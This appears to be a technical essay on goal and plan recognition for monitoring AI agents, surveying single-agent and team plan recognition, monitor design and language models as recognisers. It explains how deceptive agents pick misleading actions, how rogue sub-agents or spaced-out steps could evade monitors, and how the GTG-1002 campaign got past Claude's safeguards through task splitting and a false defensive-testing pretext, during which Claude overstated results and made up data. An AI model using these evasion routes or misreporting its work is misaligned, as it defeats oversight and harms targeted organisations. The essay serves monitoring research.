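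The 2009 method would have kept both making a purchase and choosing a supplier as possible goals, because each has an optimal plan that includes the request. The 2010 method ranks the purchase higher because an agent with that goal has more reason to make the request.

Raising $\beta$ can't push the posterior for choosing a supplier below a third, because a cost difference of zero gives a likelihood of one half however strongly the agent prefers low-cost plans. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that this one half is an approximation, because they compare only the best plan on each side and ignore how many plans there are. If there were four equally low-cost ways to check a supplier and only one used the accounts, an agent picking among them at random would make the request a quarter of the time. That likelihood of 0.25 would raise the posterior for a purchase from 0.62 to 0.75.

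### Gaps in the log

The calculation allows for missing actions, because a plan can contain the observed steps with any number of others between them, but it can't recover the evidence those actions would have provided. Suppose the agent went on to ask two rival firms for quotes. Every plan for choosing a supplier includes these requests, but they add two steps to any plan for a purchase or a renegotiation. The cost differences for the longer sequence are 2 for buying, 0 for choosing and 5 for renegotiating, and the posteriors become 0.19, 0.80 and 0.01. An observer whose log lacks the requests would think a purchase the most likely aim, even though the full log makes it quite unlikely.

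The absence of an action can be evidence, but only if the observer knows the log would have recorded the action. Ramírez and Geffner handle this case by removing the action from the model. If the run is over and a complete record of outgoing messages contains no request for a quote, the agent can't have been choosing a supplier in any of the ways the model allows. That leaves the purchase at 0.95 and the renegotiation at 0.05. The investigator therefore needs to find out what the logging system records, and whether anyone could have deleted entries, before calculating any probabilities.

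Ramírez and Geffner measured the effect of missing actions by generating plans for a hidden goal, keeping only some of the actions, and checking which goals were most likely given those. In Block Words, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With exact plan costs, the true word was always among the most likely, but it tied with several others when few actions were visible.

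| Share of actions visible | Average number of words tied for most likely |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 30% | 3.25 |
| 50% | 2.23 |
| 70% | 1.27 |
| 100% | 1.13 |

In another test, a hacker attacked a set of servers using one of about 15 possible combinations of attacks. Seeing half of the actions was enough to identify the right combination every time. In both tests the hidden plans were optimal, so the agents behaved just as the method assumes. Computing exact costs was also slow, taking 20 to 35 minutes per Block Words problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but the true word was never among the most likely words when 10 per cent of the actions were visible, and was among them only 73 per cent of the time when all the actions were visible.

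### When the inferred goal is wrong

The posteriors add up to 1 over the listed goals, so an unlisted goal gets no probability. If the agent requested the accounts because a manager suspected the supplier of fraud, the table would still give a purchase 0.62. One warning sign of a missing goal is a large positive cost difference for every listed goal. Three goals with a difference of 5 each would have posteriors of one third, which looks like ordinary uncertainty, but each would also have a likelihood below 1 per cent. An observer who reports only the posteriors hides that none of the goals explains the behaviour.

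A listed goal can also look implausible because the agent planned badly. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations by a route that isn't the shortest to any of them. The 2009 method would rule out all six, whereas the 2010 method gradually shifts its estimate to the right one. But $\beta$ only allows for inefficiency, and some mistakes make the goal permanently unreachable. If a clumsy opening offer makes the owners refuse ever to sell, no plan that includes the offer leads to a purchase, and the observer would give zero probability to the agent's real goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) notes that its own version of plan recognition as planning can't account for irreversible failures.

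An agent's goal may change partway through. Albrecht and Stone note that many early methods assume fixed behaviour, an assumption that fails when an agent revises its strategy as results arrive. The observer may then be looking for one plan to explain the whole log, when the actions before and after the change make sense separately.

A deceptive agent may choose its actions to mislead an observer about its goal. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), by Masters and Sardina, defines the task as finding a path that minimises the chance that an observer will identify the destination before the agent gets there. The agent can hide its real goal by staying on routes that suit several destinations equally well, or suggest a false one by heading for a decoy. The paper also introduces the last deceptive point, after which the real destination looks more likely than any other. The observer has less time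 to react when this point comes later in the path.

The two requests for quotes show how few steps an agent may need to deceive an observer. If the agent did intend to buy the company, those unnecessary requests would have cut the observer's estimated probability of a purchase from 0.62 to 0.19. The cost-difference method is especially easy to fool this way because it assumes that wasted steps are accidental, while an agent wasting steps on purpose can choose the most misleading ones. An observer can still watch for actions that the goal makes unavoidable, such as making an offer for the company, but by then it may be too late to intervene.

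### What the agent believes

The 2010 method assumes that the agent and the observer both know the full starting situation. When the agent is wrong about something, its actions may look pointless to an observer who knows better. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives the observer a model of the agent's beliefs as well as a model of the world.

In an example from Shvo and colleagues, Alice wants to bring a cake to her friend Eve's party at Address 1, but she believes the party is at Address 2. An observer who ignored this false belief and saw her set off for Address 2 with a cake would conclude that she isn't going to the party. In epistemic plan recognition, the observer works out what would be true after each action, both in Alice's version of the world and in the observer's own, and checks whether the goal holds at the end of each. Shvo and colleagues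 call a plan ill-formed if it reaches the goal in the actor's version but not in the observer's, and incoherent if it fails in both. Alice's plan is ill-formed, and a helpful observer could give her the right address. If she threw the cake away after buying it, her plan to bring it to the party would be incoherent.

The same methods apply to goals about what others believe. If Alice wants to surprise Eve with a cake, she may put it in a dark bag. An observer can make sense of this only by considering what Alice believes Eve will notice. An agent that deletes a log entry or words a letter vaguely may also be trying to affect what someone believes, and a list of goals that covers only contracts and ownership would omit this.

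Shvo and colleagues also call an observer's model adequate if, for every listed goal, it allows exactly the plans that would succeed according to the actor's real beliefs. They prove that when the model is adequate, no plan the actor could reasonably follow towards a listed goal will look incoherent for that goal. So if a plan looks incoherent for every goal on the list, the observer has reason to question their model of the actor's beliefs, and their list of goals, before concluding that the actor is irrational. Apparent irrationality could also mean deception, and Shvo and colleagues suggest that observers might lower their confidence when an actor seems irrational.

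Observers of AI agents have an advantage here over observers of people, because they can sometimes read the instructions and documents an agent worked from. In the supplier task, an investigator might find an out-of-date memo that lists the company as a subsidiary of the manufacturer, which would be a good explanation for some otherwise baffling steps. The investigator could then start by testing whether the agent held that false belief, since the memo's presence doesn't prove the agent relied on it.

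### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Plan recognition relies heavily on a short list of possible goals. An observer without one might try to infer the agent's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent could do or bring about. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even complete observation of a competent, honest agent doesn't determine a unique reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good.

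Less trivial alternatives also exist. Take any reward $R(s,s')$ for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, attach an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to every situation, and define

$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a plan from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the added terms cancel except for $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is the same in every final situation, each plan's total changes by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. An agent might get five points for opening a contract and lose them when it finishes the task, and it would behave exactly like an agent that got nothing for either. An observer would therefore not be justified in concluding from those points that the first agent values contracts for their own sake.

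The ambiguity gets worse if the observer also has to infer how well the agent plans. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the same behaviour could come from an agent that does its best to maximise a reward, one that does its best to minimise the negative of that reward, or one that follows a fixed routine and has no preferences. Preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably identify the first, because reversing both the reward and the agent's attitude to it barely lengthens the description. The cost-difference formula has a milder version of this problem. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every cost leaves all the likelihoods unchanged, so the observer can't distinguish a careful agent facing small costs from a careless one facing large costs.

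Assumptions from outside the data narrow the possible goals. The observer in the supplier case assumed that the agent was reasonably competent, that each step took the same effort, and that only three goals were worth considering. These assumptions are sensible for a business tool, but the observer can't confirm them from the log.

An agent's behavior in new circumstances can give further evidence of its goal. An agent that wants to own the supplier and one that only wants cheap parts may act alike as long as buying the company is the best way to get cheap parts. If the owners refuse to sell, the agent that only wants cheap parts will look for another source, while the other may not. How precisely the observer needs to identify the goal depends on the purpose. In 2023, Joar Skalse and co-authors worked out which differences between reward functions can't be resolved from various kinds of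 data, and whether those differences matter for a given use. Someone who only needs to predict the agent's next step in a familiar task can ignore many differences that would matter to someone deciding whether to give the agent new powers.

### Making goals easier to tell apart

The people who run a system can design it so that different goals require different actions early on. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, give the example of an airport where passengers enter at one point and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. Some shortest paths to both begin with the same four steps straight ahead, so in the worst case a guard can't tell where a passenger is going until the fifth step. One well-placed barrier makes the paths separate at the first step without lengthening the walk to either gate.

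Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins an optimal plan for at least two different goals:

$$wcd = \max\{|\pi| : \pi \text{ begins optimal plans for two different goals}\}.$$

This value is 4 in the original airport and 0 with the barrier. To compute it for two goals, Keren and colleagues have a planner find routes for two imaginary travellers, one for each goal. Each step the travellers take together counts as slightly shorter. The reduction is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so they stay together for as many steps as their shortest paths allow. With more than two goals, the program does this for every pair and takes the largest value.

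To reduce the measure, their program removes actions from the environment without making any goal harder to reach. It considers only actions on the paths that currently stay together longest, because removing any others would leave those paths intact. Within a 30-minute limit, it found an improvement in 47 per cent of the problems in one grid domain but only 9 per cent of the block-stacking problems. Often the goals have too much in common, or separating them would make one of them harder to reach.

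For AI agents, changing tools or permissions could serve the same purpose as a barrier. The manufacturer could keep rivals' quotes, existing agreements and company accounts in separate folders and have the agent request one at the start. If the folders were equally easy to open and each aim required a different one first, the first request would reveal the aim of an agent taking the shortest route. This guarantee covers only optimal agents whose actions the observer can see in full, so it would fail if an agent opened a folder it didn't need in order to mislead the observer.

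Later work relaxes these conditions. Keren et al., in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extend the measure to agents that take longer routes, whether deliberately or naively. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts the steps an agent can take before the visible part of its path reveals its goal, and proposes placing sensors where they would reduce that number. In Shvo and McIlraith's *Active Goal Recognition* (2020), the observer also acts during a run to gather information, which in some experiments let it recognise goals that a passive observer could not.

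### Language models as goal recognisers

All these methods need a formal description of every action and its effects. Nobody has one for an office agent with a web browser and a shell. An appealing alternative is to give the agent's log to a language model and ask what the agent was trying to do. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, ran what they describe as the first systematic test of this idea on standard planning problems. The four domains were stacking blocks, identifying a student's activity on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with dock robots.

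Each prompt contained the formal description of the domain, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The model had to score every goal so that the scores added up to 1, name the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its choice. There were 429 problems at each level of partial visibility and 163 with every action visible. Each problem had about 14 candidate goals on average.

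For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues used a program that relies on landmarks, actions that every plan for a goal must include. It computes the fraction of each goal's landmarks that appear in the log and picks the goal with the highest fraction. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of problems where the true goal was among those returned. Precision is lower when more goals are returned, so a list of four that includes the true goal scores a quarter.

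| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions visible | Accuracy, all visible | Precision, 10% visible | Precision, all visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45 | 99 | 39 | 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 97 | 28 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 79 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 45 | 16 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 25 | 3 | 24 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, looked better than the landmark program when few actions were visible, but this was because it named almost five goals per problem on average, against 1.3 for the program. With the full log, the two performed about equally well. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32 per cent with 30 per cent of the actions visible, and was no higher with the whole log than with a tenth of it. Qwen often returned nothing.

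Because all the domains were familiar, Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in their ability to integrate evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, may also have done worse partly because it worked through less of each problem before committing to an answer. It generated only about 1,200 tokens per problem, compared with between about 7,000 and 11,000 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the required format put the scores before the explanation. The researchers leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help. GPT-5.4 did worst on the dock problems, where it found the true goal only 54 per cent of the time even with a complete log of about 52 actions, and the logs of working agents can be much longer.

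Some of the errors came from gaps in the log. The prompt didn't mention that actions might be missing, and a sequence with gaps often looks impossible because a robot seems to put down something it never picked up. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ignored the inconsistency and sometimes gave every goal the same score because of it, while Qwen once labeled the sequence impossible and stopped. An investigator who uses a model this way should at least tell it which records are incomplete.

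GPT-4o's explanations were also an unreliable check on its answers. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal included a certain block when several did, and in others its stated reasons contradicted its scores. It also tended to favour whichever goal came first on the list. An observer could guard against this by shuffling the list and asking again.

In each of these problems, the recogniser had a complete list of goals and could assume that every action came from one agent. If separate agents had requested the accounts and the quotes in the supplier case, the observer would first have to decide whether the two requests belonged to the same plan.

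## Inferring a team's plan from scattered actions and messages

When several agents act, the observer also has to work out which agents are on the same team, which actions serve the same plan, and what is missing from the log. The answers depend on one another. If the agent that requested the accounts and the agent that requested the quotes are on the same team, the observer should look for a single aim that explains both requests. If they are on different teams, each request needs its own explanation, and a purchase is again the most likely reason for requesting the accounts.

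The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents can form teams in 15 ways, counting teams of one, and ten agents can do so in 115,975 ways. There are even more possibilities if agents can change teams during the run.

### The log as a matrix

*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) represents the log of agents' actions as a matrix $M$ with a row for each time step and a column for each agent, so $m_{ij}$ is what agent $j$ did at time $i$. The observer also has a library of team plans. Each plan is a smaller matrix with one column per team member, and it occurs in the log if some group of agents, matched to its columns in any order, performed exactly the actions in those columns over consecutive time steps.

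The observer has to choose plans, and the places where they occur, so that every entry of $M$ belongs to exactly one of them. Each plan $P$ has a value $v(P)$, and if several divisions of the log are possible, the observer picks the one with the largest total, $\sum v(P)$. Teams can change partway through. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, agents 1 and 2 spend one time step on a plan of their own and then join agent 4 for the remaining three steps, while agent 3 works alone throughout.

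Suppose the manufacturer has its four agents working on two jobs at once, and the observer has this log.

| Time | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests accounts | Opens contract | Finds address | Checks calendar |
| 2 | Reads accounts | Compares terms | Drafts letter | Books room |
| 3 | Summarises accounts | Lists changes | Sends letter | (missing) |

The library contains four plans, each for a team of two.

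| Team plan | One member | The other member |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Requests, reads and summarises accounts | Checks calendar, books room, invites the owners |
| Contract renewal | Opens contract, compares terms, lists changes | Finds address, drafts letter, sends letter |
| Renegotiation | Opens contract, compares terms, lists changes | Checks calendar, books room, invites the sales manager |
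| Credit check | Requests, reads and summarises accounts | Finds address, drafts letter, sends letter |

The observer has eleven of the twelve entries, including complete records for three of the agents, but can't tell which agents are working together without knowing whom agent 4 invited. If it invited the owners, agents 1 and 4 are working on a purchase, and agents 2 and 3 on a contract renewal. If it invited the sales manager, agents 2 and 4 are renegotiating, and agents 1 and 3 are running a credit check. These are the only two pairings that fit the entries.

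The observer could use the values to break the tie. If each plan's value is the logarithm of its probability, and the manufacturer picks its plans independently, the most probable division has the largest total. Companies rarely buy their suppliers, so the observer would probably settle on the renegotiation and the credit check. That guess is reasonable, but it would be wrong whenever the manufacturer was planning to buy the supplier.

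Strictly, the 2010 model can't handle this log, because a missing entry matches no plan. In *Efficient Context Free Parsing of Multi-agent Activities for Team and Plan Recognition*, Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer later extended the model to uncertain logs and to plans that the agents never finished.

### Why grouping is hard

Banerjee and colleagues proved that deciding whether a division of at least a given value exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed division quickly, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

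With several agents, the result holds even for a "flat" library, which spells out every plan step by step. With one agent and a flat library, the problem takes only polynomial time. Earlier work had shown that single-agent plan recognition is NP-complete, but only for compressed libraries, in which a few rules represent a huge number of plans.

The proof starts from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some sets in a collection can be chosen so that every element appears in exactly one of them. Each element becomes an agent with a unique sequence of actions, and each set becomes a team plan. The resulting log has no gaps or errors, so the difficulty comes entirely from deciding which agents belong to the same team. Inferring the team plans stays NP-complete even if every plan is for a team of three, or if no agent's sequence of actions appears in more than three plans.

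Some restrictions make the problem easier. *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2011) gives polynomial-time algorithms for teams that never change, provided they have at most two members, as in the supplier example, or the links between agents form a simple shape such as a star. An orchestrator surrounded by its sub-agents forms a star. If teams can change during the run, the problem is NP-complete even when the links form a single chain.

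These results describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, and a small log may still be easy. Banerjee and colleagues' program lists every place where a plan occurs, picks an entry that few of those occurrences can explain, tries one of them, and removes every other occurrence that overlaps it. In the supplier example, with the missing entry allowed to match anything, it could start from agent 4's calendar check and try the purchase. That uses agents 1 and 4, which rules out the renegotiation and the credit check and leaves the contract renewal for agents 2 and 3. The program then goes back and tries the renegotiation. It abandons a partial division once even the most valuable remaining plans could not bring its total above the best found so far. In 2,400 random problems with 20 agents and 100 time steps, this shortcut tended to save more work when there were more solutions to search.

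### Using team structure to shorten the search

Sukthankar and Sycara (2008), in *Hypothesis Pruning and Ranking for Large Plan Recognition Problems*, reduce the number of plans to consider before the search begins. They simulate military teams that split up and recruit new members. An observer can't see a team decide to split, only that fewer agents continue the old activity and that some have started a new one.

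Their program builds two lookup tables from the library in advance. One lists the plans in which a given activity can directly follow another. The other lists the plans that members who leave a team could be following, given what the team was doing just before they left and what they did next. If two agents began drafting letters after leaving a group that was studying accounts, the program would consider only plans that can start with drafting a letter after that kind of split.

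In tests with 100 agents and 20 plans, recognition took an average of 0.14 seconds on an ordinary processor of the time. Without pruning, the work grew roughly in proportion to the size of the library, but pruning with both tables kept it almost constant.

Deleting plans is risky when the observations contain errors, because one misread action can eliminate the right plan. For noisy logs, Sukthankar and Sycara therefore score plans by how many observed transitions each one explains. With 100 plans and a 50 per cent chance of misreading each action, the correct plan ranked about fifth on average, though the ranks varied widely.

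They argue that missing observations don't harm pruning, because an unrecorded transition can't eliminate a plan. This is true only if the observer knows where the gaps are. If a log omits the middle one of three actions without marking the gap, the other two look consecutive, and the program may delete the correct plan for not allowing that sequence.

The method also has to be told which agents are on which team before it starts. Sukthankar and Sycara suggest inferring this from the agents' positions, or assuming that agents doing the same thing at the same time are a team. But software agents have no positions, and team-mates in the supplier example never do the same thing.

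### Incomplete logs and missing libraries

In *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition with Partial Team Traces and Plan Libraries*, Zhuo and Li (2011) allow gaps in both the log of the team's actions and the plan library. They turn the problem into weighted conditions on true-or-false statements, then use a MAX-SAT solver to look for the truth values that satisfy conditions with the greatest total weight.

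For the supplier log, the statements could include "agents 1 and 4 are carrying out a purchase" and "agent 4 invited the owners". The conditions could require that the first statement implies the second and that agent 4 belongs to only one team. Both divisions of the log satisfy all such conditions, so the result depends on the weights. A solver normally returns only the best answer, so an observer who doesn't ask for the runner-up may never learn that another division explains the log just as well.

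In a later chapter, *Multiagent Plan Recognition from Partially Observed Team Traces*, Zhuo calls this system MARS and describes a companion, DARE, which doesn't need a library of team plans. *Action-Model Based Multi-agent Plan Recognition* sets out the idea behind DARE, which is to use descriptions of the available actions because collecting enough team plans is often difficult and expensive. Such descriptions can also help to show who is working together. For example, an agent must have accounts before it can summarise them, so an agent that summarises accounts it never requested probably got them from another agent.

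*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* extends to teams the planner-based approach that Ramírez and Geffner developed for one agent. *Team Plan Recognition*, a review by Rieffer-Champlin (2023), describes a probabilistic version by Argenta and Doyle. Each hypothesis assigns groups of agents to goals, such as agents 1 and 4 to a purchase. A planner looks for the lowest-cost plans that reach those goals and include every action the observer has seen the groups take. The lower the total cost, the more likely the hypothesis. This version works while the team is still acting, and it saves time by re-evaluating only some of the hypotheses after each new action.

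The original MAPRAP computed about 1.05 plans per goal at each time step for teams stacking blocks, compared with 0.56 for a single agent. That much planning is practical in such a simple domain, but Rieffer-Champlin reports that other planner-based methods ran out of time more often as the number of agents and possible actions grew.

Michael Shum and co-authors took a more explicitly Bayesian approach in 2019. Their model describes how agents would behave under different arrangements of teams, including teams made up of smaller teams, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the arrangement from the behaviour. In simple hunting games on a grid, the method could identify who was cooperating from a few moves, and its results closely matched people's judgements. It relies on agents acting differently when they can count on each other. Suppose a contracts agent needs the supplier's accounts and waits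 for the finance agent's copy instead of requesting its own. To use invented numbers, say it would wait with probability 0.8 if the two were a team and 0.1 if they were not. If the observer initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, the probability that they are a team rises to 0.89. The inference would be weaker if every agent in the company could open the finance agent's files, because an unrelated agent would then have just as good a reason to wait.

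### Monitoring a team by overhearing it

The methods described so far start from actions, but Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, used only the messages that agents sent each other as they worked. Their program, Overseer, monitored a team of 11 to 20 agents in a simulated evacuation of civilians. The team included helicopter pilots, a route planner and an agent that looked up threats. Four research groups had built the agents, which ran on computers in different parts of the United States. The operators sometimes had to phone one another to find out whether a run was going well.

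The agents could have reported directly to the monitor, Overseer, but this would have meant modifying software in several laboratories and sending far more messages. Regular reports from 11 agents would have taken about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, and reporting only changes of plan would have taken about 2,000. In their ordinary work the agents sent about 100 messages, each to tell the other members of a team or subteam that the sender had started or finished a named plan. On average, Overseer saw one message for every 20 changes in what the individual agents were doing.

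Overseer had a hierarchy of about 40 plans, including the order in which they could occur, and a hierarchy of teams and subteams. The operators had already written both to make the agents work together, so they were accurate and obtaining them took no extra effort.

Kaminka and colleagues first tried tracking each agent separately. They updated an agent's state from its own messages, and between messages they used each plan's average duration to guess when the agent had moved on. The resulting estimate of the team's state was right less than 4 per cent of the time. Some agents rarely sent messages, and durations varied too much for the averages to help. A flight, for example, could take from 15 seconds to almost two minutes.

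The team hierarchy let Overseer use one message as evidence about many agents. If one transport helicopter announces that it has begun transport operations, Overseer infers that the other transport helicopters have too, because their subteam carries out that plan together. The plan is also part of a larger landing manoeuvre that the transport and escort subteams perform jointly, so Overseer infers that the escorts have started their own part, even if none of them has sent a message. Kaminka and colleagues call this assumption of agreement "coherence". Used on its own, with ties broken at random, it raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points.

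Overseer also drew conclusions from silence. It's hard to predict which helicopter will find the civilians, but easy to predict that whichever one does will tell the others. Let $\pi_{XY}$ be the probability that a team moves to plan $Y$ after finishing plan $X$, and $\mu_{XY}$ the probability that at least one member announces the move. If the team has finished $X$ and moved on without a message, the probability that it moved to $Y$ is

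$$\frac{(1-\mu_{XY})\,\pi_{XY}}{\sum_Z (1-\mu_{XZ})\,\pi_{XZ}}.$$

Suppose a flight is equally likely to be followed by a landing or another flight, and the team announces 90 per cent of changes to a landing and 10 per cent of changes to another flight. If the change comes without an announcement, the probability of a landing is 0.1. If the team always announced landings, silence would rule one out. Overseer learned which changes to expect messages about by recording the agents' announcements in an earlier run.

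Over ten runs, the combination of coherence, average durations and expected messages identified the team's state correctly 84 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 72 to 97 per cent. Five people new to the task averaged about 60 per cent, although they had unlimited time and the same messages, hierarchies and durations as Overseer. Overseer did better than a human expert, Kaminka, on two of three runs and much worse on the third. Kaminka already knew those runs, so the comparison is demanding, but it involves only one person.

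When the researchers hid a random 10 per cent of the messages from Overseer, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points in two of three runs and by slightly more than 10 in the other. That run was one of two in which an unusual number of agents had crashed or stopped responding. The program's expectations about messages came from a successful run, so they didn't cover the messages a team sends while recovering from a failure.

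Coherence also greatly reduced the computation needed. If each of 11 agents could be carrying out any of 40 plans, there would be about $4 \times 10^{17}$ combinations to consider, but only 40 if they all had to follow the same plan. Overseer could therefore represent the whole team with a single copy of the plan hierarchy, and each new agent added one entry to the team hierarchy. However, Overseer couldn't represent a team whose members were following different plans when they should have been following the same one. Kaminka and colleagues say that extra checks can still detect many such disagreements.

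The 84 per cent figure measures how accurately Overseer tracked the team's progress through a plan the operators had written, not how well it could discover an unknown plan. If the pilots had abandoned the evacuation for some other objective, the program would still have estimated their position in the evacuation plan.

### Applying these methods to language-model agents

In some respects, language-model agents are easier to monitor than the helicopter team. An orchestrator usually launches a sub-agent with a tool call, so its log records a split that Sukthankar and Sycara would have had to infer. Some messages are also predictable because the software requires them. For example, a sub-agent in Anthropic's Agent SDK returns a final message to its orchestrator, and an observer who finds none can infer that the sub-agent is still running or has failed. This inference reveals little about the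 overall plan, but it helps distinguish an unfinished step from a missing record.

Launch records show only the teams that the system created officially. They would have listed the note-sharing agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' arithmetic experiment as separate, and would not have shown the message board that OpenAI's agents used in the attack on Hugging Face. In such cases the observer still has to infer membership from behaviour, for example by checking whether one agent used information that only another had.

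The assumption of a known plan library fits much less well, because language-model orchestrators make up a plan for each task and may revise it as results arrive. An observer could ask another model to propose candidate plans, but the correct one might not be among them. Action models are more promising, at least for narrow tools such as a calendar, whose effects are much easier to describe than those of a shell.

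Plans are also harder to infer when agents change roles. The matrix model lets agents move between teams, but it assigns each action to exactly one plan. A single summary of the supplier's accounts could serve both a credit check and a purchase, and assigning it to only one would hide evidence for the other. An agent may also alternate between two jobs, and *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* proves that this kind of interleaving makes plan recognition NP-complete even for one agent.

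Free-text messages are also harder to interpret. The evacuation agents used a fixed format to name the plan they were starting or finishing, and Overseer treated each message as certain. A language-model agent might write "the numbers look fine, go ahead", which names no plan and makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier messages. The observer would need a person or another model to translate such messages into events, and some translations would be wrong. So scoring plans, as Sukthankar and Sycara do with noisy logs, is safer than deleting every plan that seems to conflict with a message.

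Kaminka and colleagues also assume that the agents tell each other the truth and don't try to prevent overhearing. They argue that the messages are meant for team-mates and that the team's own operator runs the monitor. This argument is reasonable for a team doing what its operator wants, but it is weakest for agents that have taken up an unauthorised objective, since they may have a reason to mislead the operator. The coherence assumption fails in a similar way, because a monitor that assumes the agents agree will tend to infer that a rogue sub-agent is following the same plan as its team-mates.

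An observer may not need to explain the whole log, however. A program can easily check whether one particular team plan occurs in a complete matrix by testing, for each possible starting time, whether enough agents performed each of the plan's columns. It doesn't have to divide up the remaining actions, so the NP-completeness result doesn't apply. A company could list the team plans it most wants to catch, such as one agent collecting passwords while another prepares to copy files to an outside server, and search only for those. This search would miss any harmful plan not on the list, and agents could evade it by spacing out their steps or reordering them.

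## When each task looks harmless but the combination is not

Most safety checks on AI agents cover one request or one conversation at a time. A model decides whether to refuse the current request, and a monitor (a program that flags harmful-looking activity by agents) often reviews each session without any record of earlier ones. Each of these judgements can be right on the evidence available even when the agents' combined work is harmful.

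Take four tasks: scanning a network, testing some passwords, querying a database and sorting the files that come back. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker who needs all four, and that every other user has a 1 per cent chance of needing any given one, independently of the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

| Tasks the observer can link to one user | Probability that the user is an attacker |
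|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 99.99% |

Someone who sees a single task should treat it as harmless, and will be right 99 times in 100. The same is true of four people who each see a different task. But someone who knows that all four tasks came from one user should treat the set as harmful. This case is milder than the pure synergy of the two contract readers, because each task carries some evidence of harm, though too little to act on.

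Now suppose one user in 10,000 is a security tester whom a company has hired to break into its own network. The tester needs the same four tasks, so the probability that a user with all four is an attacker falls from 99.99 to 50 per cent. Collecting more tasks of this kind won't help the observer tell the two apart, so the observer has to find out whether the network's owner gave permission.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

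Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who posed as testers of this sort. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

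The attackers built a framework around Claude Code in which Claude acted as both the orchestrator and the sub-agents. The sub-agents' tasks included scanning for vulnerabilities, checking whether stolen passwords worked, extracting data and moving from one machine to others on the same network. According to Anthropic, each task appeared legitimate in isolation, and Claude carried them out without access to the wider malicious context. The attackers also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing.

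Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and deciding which data to take. An observer could probably have learned more about the plan from those few approvals than from any single task.

It is unclear how much dividing the work mattered. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, says the campaign got past safeguards primarily by splitting the work into individually benign steps. Anthropic, however, calls role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The tasks it describes include extracting password hashes and creating a backdoor account, which look harmful on their own unless the network's owner has agreed to them. The two explanations are compatible, since dividing the work hid the overall pattern and the role-play gave an innocent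 reason for steps that still looked suspicious. But a monitor that only combined the tasks would still have had to decide whether to believe that reason.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it describes only as suspicious activity, which a later investigation identified as espionage. The full report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" without naming the signal. It does mention that the operation peaked at thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, and Anthropic reads this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human. Neither pattern would be visible in a single task. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

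Claude had also kept files on the services it found, the passwords it collected and the progress of each attack. Files like these could save an investigator a lot of work, but Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who trusted the notes without checking them would overestimate what the attackers achieved.

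Security researchers outside the company soon questioned the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Others complained that the report lacks technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that defenders could check against their own systems. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is especially hard to assess because Anthropic says it comes from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't show the calculation. These objections mostly concern how autonomous and how novel the attack was. The claim that the tasks looked legitimate individually is more plausible, though it too depends on the company's reading of logs that outsiders can't examine.

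### Whole and divided tasks in DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides laboratory evidence on the same question. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. A language model divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

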